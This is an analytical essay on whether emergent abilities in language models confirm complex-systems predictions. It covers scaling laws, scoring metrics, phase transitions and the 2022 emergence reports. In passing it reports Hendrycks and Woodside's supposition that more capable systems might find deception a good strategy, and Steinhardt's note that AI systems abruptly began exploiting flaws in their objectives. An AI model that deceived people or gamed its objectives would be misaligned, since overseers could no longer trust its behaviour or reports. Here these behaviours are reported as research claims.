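# Emergent Abilities in Language Models as a Test of Complex-Systems Predictions

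## Scaling curves, metrics and phase transitions

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Larger models can do many things that smaller ones fail at, from adding three-digit numbers to writing code. In 2022 researchers reported that some of these abilities seemed to appear abruptly as models grew, and called them emergent abilities. Writers who regard neural networks as complex systems had expected similar jumps, so the reports seemed to support their view. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in 2023 that the jumps came from how researchers had scored the models' answers. The disagreement is still taught as part of the subject. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as among the most interesting phenomena of scaling, and then explains the objection.

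Understanding the dispute requires some ideas from machine learning about how researchers measure models, and some from physics about how large collections of things change state.

### Loss and scaling laws

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, in many small steps so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated it at six operations per parameter per token. By this estimate, a model with one billion parameters needs about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations to train on ten billion tokens. "Scale" means the size of a training run, measured by parameters, training data or compute.

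The standard measure of how well a model predicts text is cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If a model gives the three tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.46 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Lower is better: a model that was always certain of the right token would have a loss of 0, and one that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens of Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8.

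Kaplan and colleagues trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web text and plotted loss against scale. The points fell close to a simple curve. For models with ample data, trained nearly as far as training would take them, the curve was

L(N) = (N/c)^(−a)

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters (leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions), c a fitted constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³, and a an exponent of about 0.076. A fitted formula of this sort is a scaling law, and this one is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent is small, so progress is slow and steady. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. Between 150 million and 1.5 billion parameters the formula has the loss falling from 2.74 to 2.30 nats, which means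 that the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) rises from about 6% to about 10%. Similar laws held for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050.

The figure of 0.076 is now mainly of historical interest. It belongs to one dataset and one form of the equation. That form cannot hold indefinitely, because it implies that the loss approaches zero, while natural text is partly unpredictable however much the reader knows. Kaplan and colleagues also said that the trend must level off. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts that later groups added a constant to the power law, which Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted in 2022 as the loss that no model can remove. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says the reason for the power law is still unclear, and *From Approximation to Emergence*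 (2026) advises treating it as a local empirical model, since different regimes can have different slopes. Anyone who extends the line to a larger model is therefore relying on the observed trend to continue, not on a settled theory.

Lower loss may not mean better performance on a particular task, because loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and few of those tokens have to do with, say, arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether steady improvement in loss would lead to improvement on the tasks people care about. Answering that question requires testing models on those tasks directly.

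### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers and a rule, or metric, for marking responses. The choice of metric can considerably change how well a model appears to perform. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Berti and colleagues, uses the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724 as an example. If a model answers 2724, a metric that requires an exact match gives it no credit, while one that marks each digit separately gives it three out of four.

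Exact match gives credit only if the whole answer is right, so this answer scores 0, as would 5130, which has every digit wrong. Token edit distance separates the two by counting the tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn each into the correct answer. If each digit is a token, the distance is 1 for 2724 and 4 for 5130. The survey criticizes this metric because closeness as a string is a poor guide to closeness as a number. For example, 2724 is off by 7,000 and 9723 is off by 1, yet both are one edit away from 9724.

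Now turn the sum into a multiple-choice question with four options. The model gives each option a probability, and its choice is the option with the highest one. Accuracy is 1 if that option is correct and 0 otherwise. The Brier score uses all four probabilities: for each option, take the difference between the probability and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), square it, and add up the squares. Lower is better. Here are two invented models beside an even guess:

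| | 9724 (correct) | 9714 | 9624 | 8724 | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even guess | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 on average | 0.75 |
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Larger model | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.515 |

For the smaller model, the squares are 0.49, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.70. The larger model gives the right answer only a somewhat higher probability, but accuracy on this question rises from 0% to 100%, while the Brier score improves moderately.

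The Brier score can also be misleading. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the correct option 0.25 and puts the other 0.75 on a single wrong option has a Brier score of 1.125. If a larger model spreads that 0.75 evenly over three wrong options, the score improves to 0.75, even though the model is now guessing evenly and the correct option is no more likely than before.

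Researchers call a metric continuous if it changes gradually with the probabilities a model assigns, as the Brier score does. Accuracy on a single question is discontinuous because it stays at zero until the correct option becomes more probable than every other option, then jumps to one. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) also classes exact match as discontinuous, because an answer can get closer to the reference without changing the score. Token edit distance is an intermediate case because it changes in whole steps on a single answer but improves with every token the model gets right. Schaeffer and colleagues based their 2023 argument on these differences.

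### The complex-systems framing

The complex-systems framing is the view that a neural network consists of many interacting parts, and that nobody can work out its collective behaviour by studying those parts in isolation. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, applies this view both to AI systems and to the societies that use them.

The best-known slogan about emergence comes from the title of a physics paper, *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972). Anderson took it for granted that minds, bodies and inanimate matter all obey the same basic laws, but he denied that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct everything else from them. Many scientists had drawn that conclusion from the success of fundamental physics. Anderson answered that psychology is not applied biology, nor is biology applied chemistry.

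Anderson's main evidence was broken symmetry. In a recollection published by the American Institute of Physics (1991), he described it as the ability of a large collection of simple objects to abandon its own symmetry and that of the forces governing it. For example, the laws that govern atoms favour no particular place, but the atoms of a crystal settle into rows at particular places. The crystal becomes rigid, which no single atom is, so pushing one face moves the whole block.

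The framing differs from two other ways of predicting what a larger system will do. One is to extrapolate a trend, which works well for some properties and badly for others. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, gives the example of gold. Twice as much gold has twice the mass, so mass can be extrapolated from a single atom, but shininess cannot, because a large grain of gold is shiny and an atom is not. The other way is to explain the system from its parts, which for a neural network would mean deducing the behaviour of the whole from individual parameters and units. McKenzie points out that even when physicists know exactly how a solid's atoms are arranged, they find it extremely difficult to predict whether it will be a magnet, a metal, an insulator or a superconductor.

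The idea that "more is different" is compatible with smooth laws. Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the bulk properties of a gas without most of the details of its molecules. They also quoted Anderson's phrase and warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes in what models can do. But we can't use "more is different" to predict which quantities will follow a smooth law, which new properties will appear, or at what size. Physicists can make much better predictions where they have a worked-out theory of a phase transition.

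### A phase transition in a random graph

A phase transition is a sharp change in a system's collective state as one quantity, the control parameter, passes a critical value. Another quantity, the order parameter, describes the collective state. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives temperature and the number of components as examples of control parameters, and magnetisation as an example of an order parameter.

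The random graph of Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi is a simple example of a phase transition. It has a large number of nodes, and each pair is linked at random with the same small probability. The control parameter is k, the average number of links per node. The order parameter is S, the share of all nodes in the largest connected cluster. Newman's *Random graphs as models of networks* illustrates the two extremes with conversations. Linking people who have spoken to each other in the last 60 seconds gives scattered pairs and small groups, while linking people who have ever spoken puts most of them in one enormous cluster.

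*The structure and function of complex networks* gives a short derivation of how S depends on k. A node lies outside the giant cluster only if all its neighbours do. Each neighbour lies outside with probability 1 − S. The number of neighbours varies at random around k, following a Poisson distribution, and averaging over that distribution gives a probability of exp(−kS) that every neighbour lies outside. This must equal 1 − S, so

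S = 1 − exp(−kS)

S = 0 always satisfies the equation, and it is the only meaningful solution as long as k is at most 1. When k is above 1, a second, positive solution appears, which gives the size of the giant cluster. This is because, when one explores the graph outwards from a single node, each node reached leads on average to k new ones. The exploration therefore dies out if k is below 1 but can keep growing if k is above 1.

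Solving the equation gives S = 0 at k = 0.9, about 0.18 at 1.1, 0.58 at 1.5 and 0.80 at 2. In a graph of a million nodes, going from k = 0.9 to k = 1.1 means increasing the number of links from 450,000 to 550,000. At k = 0.9 the largest cluster has roughly 1,400 nodes, according to a formula for large graphs in Nachmias and Peres, *Component sizes of the random graph outside the scaling window*. At k = 1.1 it has about 176,000. The number of links increases linearly with k, with no visible change at k = 1.

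A different measurement, the average size of the cluster around a randomly chosen node, rises before the transition. Below the transition it equals 1/(1 − k), which is 2 at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. An observer who knew to track this quantity could anticipate the transition and estimate where it would occur before any giant cluster existed.

The transition is sharp in the sense that S leaves zero at a definite point, k = 1, and then climbs steeply, so the curve has a corner but no jump. Physicists call this a continuous transition, in contrast to a first-order transition such as boiling, in which density changes discontinuously. Even the corner exists only in the limit of an infinite graph. *Multiscale genesis of a tiny giant for percolation on scale-free random graphs* (2021) explains that a finite graph changes over a critical window rather than at a single transition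 value. For the Erdős–Rényi graph with n nodes, Nachmias and Peres set out that the width of this window shrinks as n^(−1/3), so it is about 0.1 wide in k for a thousand nodes and 0.01 for a million. Any real system is finite, so its curve is smooth when examined closely enough, even where the theory of the infinite system has a corner.

A sudden change also need not produce a new kind of property. A liquid's density jumps when it boils, but McKenzie considers the difference between liquid and gas one of degree, because at suitable pressures and temperatures a liquid can become a gas, or the reverse, without any discontinuity. Conversely, some materials, including glasses, acquire new properties through a gradual crossover.

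### Two senses of "emergence"

"Emergent" has two meanings in this literature. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and added that it could not be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' performance. In practice, they looked for scores that stay at chance up to some scale and then rise well above it. Emergence in this sense depends only on how models of different sizes perform on a task, so it can be established without looking inside them.

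In complexity science, emergence is the appearance of collective variables that allow a shorter description of a system that still predicts its behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a fluid, which can be described by the position and momentum of every molecule or by a few bulk quantities such as total mass and pressure. The bulk quantities predict the flow without the molecular details. Emergence in this sense need not be abrupt. Showing it in a language model requires evidence about how the network is organised, because a task score does not show whether a shorter description of the network exists.

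## What was predicted before the 2022 reports

By 1987, physicists were predicting that artificial networks would change abruptly as they became more connected. Over the next few years, others worked out when a very simple neural network would jump from poor to perfect performance. Predictions about large modern models came in early 2022 and rested mostly on analogies and on jumps that researchers had already seen. The credit that the complex-systems framing deserves for anticipating emergent abilities depends on what these researchers actually predicted and what they already knew.

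### Huberman and Hogg's prediction

In 1987, Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto predicted that large AI systems would undergo "sudden phase transitions" as their connectivity passed a critical value. Many AI programs of the time searched through possibilities or followed links in a store of concepts. Huberman and Hogg treated both as processes that set off further processes.

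Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a plain account of the model. Each process sets off z others on average, so there are on average z processes one step from the start, z² two steps away, and so on. If z is below 1, the total is

1 + z + z² + … = 1/(1 − z)

If z is 1 or more, the total is infinite. The formula for the total is the same as the one for the average cluster size in a random graph below its transition, with z in place of k. In a real program the chain has to stop, which smooths the change. At z = 1.1, a chain limited to 20 levels contains about 57 processes, and one limited to 100 levels contains about 138,000.

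This might matter in practice for a search program, because a slightly worse rule of thumb can make a manageable search hopeless. Suppose that every position in a puzzle offers five moves, and that a rule of thumb fails to rule out each wrong move with probability p. Then z = 5p. By Luu's formula, a long search examines on average 1.4 positions per level when p is 0.1, 8.6 when p is 0.19, and about 81 when p is 0.199. From p = 0.2 upwards, the number per level grows without limit as the search gets deeper.

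Luu does not find these results very surprising, because the models closely resemble percolation and random graphs, which mathematicians already knew to have phase transitions. I think that is a fair criticism of the results' novelty, but it also means that the mathematics was well established. It was still unclear whether working AI systems were similar enough to the models for the results to apply.

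### A test on spreading activation

Shrager, Hogg and Huberman (1987), in *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks*, tested the prediction on a method that psychologists and AI researchers both used. In a spreading activation network, each node stands for an item such as a concept, and links join related items. A program activates one node, lets the activation flow along the links, and treats the most active nodes as the most relevant. The activation at step N follows the rule

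A(N) = C(N) + (1 − γ)A(N − 1) + αR·A(N − 1)

Here A lists the activation of every node and C lists the input from outside. The relaxation rate γ is the share of its activation that a node loses at each step, α sets how much it passes on, and R describes how that amount is divided among its neighbours. The parameter μ is the average number of links per node.

The ratio of α to γ determines whether activity settles. If the active nodes all have links, each step multiplies total activity by 1 − γ + α and then adds the outside input. When α is 0.4 and γ is 0.6, the total settles at 5 times the input. At 0.48 and 0.52 it settles at 25 times the input, and at 0.5 and 0.5 it never settles. The number of links determines how far activity can travel. With fewer than one link per node on average, activity stays near its source even if it grows forever, but with more links it can reach distant parts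 of the network.

Shrager and colleagues ran 25 trials per experiment on networks of 100 nodes with randomly placed links. In one pair of experiments, they kept α/γ at 1.5 and raised the number of links from 20 to 100, which takes μ from 0.4 to 2. The theory puts the transition at 50 links, where μ is 1. The share of active nodes rose smoothly through this point, as expected in such a small network. But the variation between trials, relative to their average, was greatest at about 50 links. Physicists look for large fluctuations like these near a phase transition, so they helped locate a change that was hard to see in the average curve.

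In the other pair, Shrager and colleagues kept the number of links at 20 or 70 and raised α/γ from 2/3 to 1.5. The network always settled when the ratio was below 1, but above 1 activity kept growing until it reached the limit at which the program stopped. They concluded that researchers should expect abrupt transitions where they had generally assumed fairly smooth ones, and that small systems might not show features that would dominate large ones.

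The prediction came before the test and the test confirmed it, but the system tested was a simulation built to satisfy the theory's assumptions. The result is much weaker evidence about language models, because connectivity and scale are different quantities. A network of 100 nodes with 40 links and a network of a million nodes with 400,000 links both have μ = 0.8, so they lie on the same side of the transition. Enlarging a network at constant μ makes the transition sharper but does not move the network across it. In a language model, designers decide which units connect to which, and even small models have far more than one connection per unit.

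The argument applies better to a system that adds links as it learns. Shrager and colleagues had such systems in mind and cited the psychologist John Anderson's theory of memory, in which learning can add links between existing items. Even for these systems, the argument concerns how far activity spreads, which may or may not help the system do anything useful. If activating "canary" eventually activates every concept in memory, the program has become worse at finding the relevant ones.

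### A perceptron that suddenly generalises

Physicists who studied learning came closer to the later debate because they asked how well a network would perform on examples it had not seen. Their simplest case was the perceptron, a network with a single output. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the total is positive and no otherwise.

In the standard set-up, a "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels random inputs, and a "student" has to find weights that give the same labels. Around 1990, Géza Györgyi and others calculated that if every weight is either +1 or −1, the student would jump to perfect generalisation, labelling every new input correctly, once the number of examples per weight passed a critical value. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) gives this value as 1.245.

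A rough count explains the jump. With 1,000 weights, about 10¹⁸² possible students differ from the teacher in exactly 150 weights. Each disagrees with the teacher on about 25% of random inputs, so each new example eliminates about a quarter of those that remain, and it takes about 1,440 examples to eliminate practically all of them. Only 1,000 students differ from the teacher in a single weight. Each disagrees on just 2% of inputs, but there are so few that 500 examples usually eliminate them all. The students closest to the teacher therefore disappear long before those that differ in 150 weights. Just before the transition, a typical surviving student still gets about a quarter of new inputs wrong, and just after it only the teacher remains.

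This count puts the transition too high, at around 1.45 examples per weight, because a few unusually uninformative sets of examples inflate the average number of survivors. The figure of 1.245 comes from the replica method, a powerful but non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered materials. Mathematicians later confirmed the main result. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* proved that the student almost certainly has no alternative to the teacher's weights at 2.0821 examples per weight. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) proved that the replica predictions were correct for a broad class of such problems, and put the transition at about 1.249.

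So the theory correctly locates a jump in performance for at least one neural network, and it also explains when to expect no jump. If weights can take any value, there are always students a little closer to the teacher, and the error shrinks gradually as examples rule out the more distant ones. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, found that when the training error varies smoothly with continuous weights, the error on new inputs eventually falls in proportion to one over the number of examples. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, drew the same contrast between smooth networks, whose error follows a power law, and networks with discrete weights, whose error can jump.

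Language models train with weights that vary almost continuously, so someone who applied this theory to them in 1992 would have had more reason to expect a smooth curve than a jump, at least in this simple setting. The theory's control parameter is the ratio of examples to weights rather than scale, so making a model larger without adding data moves it away from the transition.

Whether a perceptron with binary weights improves abruptly or gradually on a given task can also depend on how it is trained. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* describes one in which training adjusts continuous parameters that set the probability of each weight being +1 or −1. With this method, the transition from poor to perfect generalisation becomes continuous and occurs at about 1.7 examples per weight.

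The theory is also hard to apply to today's networks because the early calculations assume that training has reached a statistical equilibrium, like a gas that has settled to a steady temperature. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts the warning that deep learning operates far from equilibrium, so "phase transition" is a metaphor there for a qualitative change in how training proceeds. The metaphor may still suggest useful experiments, but it doesn't yield numerical predictions like 1.245.

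### Steinhardt's forecast

In January 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argued that future AI systems would differ qualitatively from existing ones. He started from Anderson's "more is different". He thought most machine-learning researchers predict the future by extending trends. He was sympathetic to this habit but expected new behaviour that no existing trend would reveal.

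He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase, and "phase transition" only for sharp changes, though people often treat the two as the same. A nuclear reaction starts suddenly once uranium is packed densely enough, whereas labour specialises more gradually as a population grows. Under his definition of emergence, a gradual improvement could still confirm his main prediction if it ended in something qualitatively new.

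Steinhardt's evidence consisted of four episodes from the history of machine learning:

- **Storage.** Cheap storage let researchers learn from large collections of data. Warren Weaver had proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and around $9,000 in 1990.
- **Computing power.** Faster hardware and more data made it practical to train deep neural networks, which had done worse than simpler methods when resources were scarce.
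- **Few-shot learning.** GPT-2 and GPT-3, two language models from OpenAI, could perform tasks after seeing a few examples in their input. Nobody had trained them specifically to do this. On one translation test, GPT-3 models went from a score of 5 to a score of 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters.
- **Grokking.** On some artificial problems, a network got every training example right after 1,000 steps but almost every new example wrong. Its performance on new examples began to rise sharply after around 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by a million.

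Of these episodes, only few-shot learning involves larger models doing something that smaller ones of the same type could not, which is what the later dispute is about. Storage and computing power changed which methods researchers found worthwhile, but that could happen even if every method improved smoothly, because one method can still overtake another. Grokking happens as a single network trains for longer, with no change in its size. Steinhardt also listed some less clear-cut cases, including the arithmetic results for GPT-3 and a finding that AI systems sometimes began to exploit flaws in their objectives abruptly as they grew.

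Steinhardt dated the four episodes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and predicted from them that trends would break "more and more often". This prediction extrapolates a trend from four dates, and recent events are easier to remember than old ones. He acknowledged that selection and recency had probably affected the list. He still thought his point would hold with more carefully selected examples, and offered to bet any reader who disagreed that there would be more phase transitions.

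He deserves some credit for offering to bet, since it shows that he meant the forecast to be capable of failing. But he named no ability, model size or date that would settle the bet, and gave no test for whether a change was sharp. He also used "phase transition" inconsistently. He had just reserved the term for sharp changes, but in making the forecast he applied it to all four episodes, including cheaper storage, whose effects took years.

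In an appendix, Steinhardt wrote that four cases might be cherry-picked, so he also looked at how common emergence is in other sciences. He considered biology the best comparison, because evolution and training both shape complicated objects out of simple parts. His examples included gecko foot pads, which need enough keratin to form fine bristles, and fruit fly eyes, which contain 16,000 cells and can barely make out objects. He also mentioned ant colonies, cities and quantum computers. He concluded that emergence should be the default expectation for machine learning, and said this comparison had changed his mind about as much as the historical episodes had.

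I don't think the appendix is strong enough evidence for that. To find out how common emergence is, one would have to count the cases in which an increase in quantity brought no qualitative change, such as the mass of a lump of gold, as well as the cases in which it did. A list of striking examples shows that qualitative change is possible in many fields, but it is weak evidence of how often to expect such change, and even weaker evidence of how often the change will be sudden.

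Steinhardt argued that empirical findings often continue to hold even where emergence is common, and gave physics and biology as examples. He hoped that controlled experiments on neural networks, which are easy to run, would reveal robust regularities within five years.

### Hendrycks and Woodside's broader claim

In May 2022, shortly before Wei and colleagues published their paper, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside applied complex-systems ideas to AI safety. They argued that deep learning systems have the hallmarks of other complex systems, such as power grids, ant colonies and economies. If so, people who want to make AI safe can learn from many kinds of system instead of relying on a single comparison with rockets or power plants.

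Their list of hallmarks included emergence, in which unplanned capabilities can "turn on" spontaneously. They also drew on John Gall's 1975 book on how systems fail, which includes the maxim that a large system made by enlarging a small one does not behave like the small one. They took this to mean that bigger models would acquire properties that smaller ones lacked altogether. Their example was deception, which may be a poor strategy for a weak system but a good one for a more capable system. Because such capabilities might arrive without warning, they wanted researchers to develop some safeguards before anyone knew the safeguards were needed.

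Hendrycks and Woodside described complex-systems theory as "predictive—not just explanatory". Their main support was that several important ideas in AI safety turn out to be instances of more general principles about systems. But if safety researchers already had those ideas, matching them to older maxims shows only that the maxims are useful for organising existing knowledge. Showing that the maxims are predictive would require deriving something from them that people did not yet expect. Gall could not have fitted his maxim to neural networks in 1975, but in 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside could choose, from a whole book of maxims, the ones that seemed to suit neural networks.

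Their list of hallmarks also included the smooth scaling laws for loss. The same system can show both smooth trends and sudden changes, as when a gas obeys simple laws until it condenses. But if both smooth curves and sudden capabilities are typical of complex systems, observing either one is little evidence that the framing is right. The framing is predictive only if we can use it to work out in advance which quantities will change smoothly and which will jump.

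### Five claims

The predictions included several claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. In the table, "trend extrapolation" means extending the curves measured on smaller models, without using any theory of emergence.

| Claim | Who made it | What would count against it | What trend extrapolation would predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty: larger models will have abilities that smaller ones lack | Steinhardt; Hendrycks and Woodside | Sensitive tests find weaker versions of the same abilities in smaller models | Existing abilities improve |
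| Abruptness: abilities will appear over a narrow range of scale | Steinhardt, for some cases; Hendrycks and Woodside, by implication. Huberman and Hogg predicted abrupt change with connectivity, and Seung and colleagues with examples per weight | Performance rises gradually over a wide range of scale on metrics that register partial progress | Performance follows a smooth curve |
| Unforeseeability: smaller models will not show when or whether an ability will appear | Steinhardt; Hendrycks and Woodside | Forecasters use smaller models to say in advance which ability will appear and at what scale, and are right | The curve for smaller models continues to larger ones |
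| Reorganisation: a new ability reflects a change in the network's internal organisation | Huberman and Hogg, for linked processes; only implied for large neural networks | Larger models use the same internal mechanism as smaller ones, with fewer errors | Nothing definite, since it concerns only measured performance |
| Hazard: the new properties will include dangerous ones, such as deception | Steinhardt, for new kinds of failure in general; Hendrycks and Woodside, for deception | Larger models show only the failures already visible in smaller ones | Known failures become more or less common at their present rate |

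Evidence for one claim need not support the others. Steinhardt separated emergence from phase transitions, which allows for an ability that is new but develops gradually. An abrupt change may also be foreseeable. For example, anyone who tracks the average cluster size in a random graph can see its transition coming. A dangerous property could also develop slowly and visibly, and the hazard claim would then be right even though the unforeseeability claim was wrong.

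Novelty is the hardest claim to refute, because if a small model shows a trace of the ability, supporters of the claim can reply that a trace does not count. Abruptness is easier to test, but only if people agree beforehand on the metric and on how narrow the range of scale must be. None of these authors specified either. The claim of unforeseeability is always provisional, because a failed forecast may mean only that the forecaster used a poor method.

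### Prediction and accommodation

A theory accommodates a result if the people who developed it already knew the result and made the theory fit it, and predicts the result if they did not know it. Scientists often find predictions more impressive, and philosophers have disagreed about why, since a theory fits a result equally well whichever came first.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave one answer in 2004, based on curve fitting. A curve with enough adjustable terms can pass through every known point, including the random errors, but it will then predict new points badly, a problem statisticians call overfitting. Someone who has seen all the data may overfit without realising it, and a correct prediction is evidence that they did not. On this account, whether the theory came before the results does not matter in itself. If we can check that a theory was not overfitted, known results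 may support it just as well as new ones.

People who use the complex-systems framing risk choosing an analogy to fit results they already know, much as someone might adjust the terms of a curve to fit data. They can compare a neural network to a gas that obeys the ideal gas law when loss falls smoothly, or to boiling water when test scores jump. Each analogy fits its result, but neither would have let us predict whether to expect a smooth change or a jump.

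On these grounds, the predictions deserve different amounts of credit. Huberman and Hogg predicted a critical value before Shrager and colleagues tested it, and the experiments agreed, although the paper containing the prediction was still in press. The physicists who studied perceptrons gave a precise figure that later proofs supported. Both are good predictions, but they concern systems very different from language models. Steinhardt's forecast was about the right kind of system, but he already knew about grokking and GPT-3's arithmetic results. Those results can motivate his view but can't also test it. A test would require later findings on abilities or models he had not considered.

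A correct prediction is only weak evidence for a view if it also follows from rival views. Suppose we give the complex-systems framing and trend extrapolation a probability of 50% each, and then learn that a larger model can do something that smaller ones failed at. This result might have a probability of 95% under the framing and 90% under trend extrapolation, because a model that improves steadily will eventually pass a test it used to fail. The result is then 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, times as probable under the framing. Multiplying our original odds by this likelihood ratio raises the framing's probability from 50% to just 51%. Ten independent results of this kind would raise it only to 63%, and results from similar models on similar tasks are not independent.

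A jump might remain even on a metric that registers partial progress. If this result has a probability of 50% under the framing and 10% under trend extrapolation, observing it raises the framing's probability from 50% to 83%. If the jump disappears instead, the framing's probability falls from 50% to 36%. This test can support the framing much more strongly, but it can also count somewhat against it.

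I made up these probabilities for illustration. The method is hard to apply to the real dispute because Steinhardt, Hendrycks and Woodside did not give any of their own. Someone who thinks the framing strongly implied abrupt jumps will treat the disappearance of those jumps as a serious failure, while someone who thinks it implied only new abilities will hardly count that against it.

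## The 2022 reports of emergent abilities

In three papers published between February and June 2022, researchers compared language models of different sizes and reported that some abilities had appeared abruptly. They relied heavily on test results for existing models, including the GPT-3 arithmetic scores that Steinhardt had seen before making his forecast. Other results were new, including those for PaLM, which Google announced in April.

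### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that developers can forecast a model's loss quite accurately but can't predict what the model will be able to do. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day. Similarly, performance on a single task can change quickly while the average loss hardly moves.

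They gave three examples from earlier work. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, small versions of DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. When Google's program-writing models grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of their programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13%, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

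The program-writing result is less abrupt than it sounds, because doubling the model's size roughly doubled the score. If the score were also proportional to size for smaller models, it would be 0.6% at 6.8 billion parameters and 0.06% at 680 million, and gains that small look negligible on a chart with a logarithmic size axis. Scores on three-digit addition rose faster at first, about eightfold between 6 and 13 billion parameters.

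Ganguli and colleagues also noted that an ability can surprise people because nobody has tried the input that reveals it. To illustrate this, they gave language models short descriptions of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. They chose this task because they thought nobody should use language models for it. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, nearly as often as COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm that was right 66% of the time. When the description included race, the model's false-alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

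This ratio rose smoothly with model size, starting at about 12 billion parameters, and so did the toxicity of the models' writing in a separate test. These experiments support the claim that larger models can have new harmful properties, but the harms the researchers measured grew gradually. They were unforeseen only in that someone had to think to look for them.

### BIG-bench's scores for smooth and sudden improvement

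BIG-bench, which followed in June, was a much larger effort. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, a thesis by one of the contributors, 450 authors at 132 institutions assembled 204 tasks that they believed to be beyond the models of the time. They tested models with millions to hundreds of billions of parameters and devised two measures of how a task's score changes with model size, called linearity and breakthroughness.

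Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, use the same definitions. List a task's scores in order of model size, and let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. Then take the steps from each score to the next:

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

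One very large step greatly increases the mean of the squares but may leave the median unchanged, so it lowers linearity without lowering breakthroughness. Here are some invented scores for models of four sizes:

| Scores (%) | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 10, 12, 14, 70 | 1.9 | 30 |
| 10, 11, 12, 70 | 1.8 | 60 |
| 10, 10.1, 10.2, 13 | 1.9 | 30 |

Linearity can't exceed the number of steps, and it equals that number when every step is the same size. Breakthroughness has no upper limit and is very sensitive to small differences among the low scores. For example, changing 12 and 14 to 11 and 12 doubles it. It also doesn't depend on how much the model improves overall, so the last row has the same breakthroughness as the second, although the score rises by only 3 points.

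The tasks with high linearity included factual questions based on Wikidata and a set of linguistic mappings (Ye, Fu and colleagues, *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, 2023). Tasks such as modified arithmetic, identifying figures of speech and naming chemical elements typically had high breakthroughness. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) reports that tasks that depended on knowledge or memorisation tended to improve gradually, while breakthroughs occurred on tasks with several steps or with brittle metrics, which can score a slightly wrong answer as a complete failure. The BIG-bench paper reported that some of the jumps disappeared when answers received partial credit, so the main objection to emergent abilities was already in circulation in June 2022.

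### Eight tasks and a definition

Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* in the same month. They took Steinhardt's definition of emergence, which he had based on Anderson's essay, and narrowed it to abilities that appear only in larger models. Citing Huberman and Hogg, they also called the appearance of these abilities a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems.

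Wei and colleagues claim that nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models. This is true if the only thing to extrapolate is a score that stays at chance, but some other measurement of those models might have given warning. Some phase transitions, like the one in a random graph, do give advance warning, so physicists do not define phase transitions as unpredictable.

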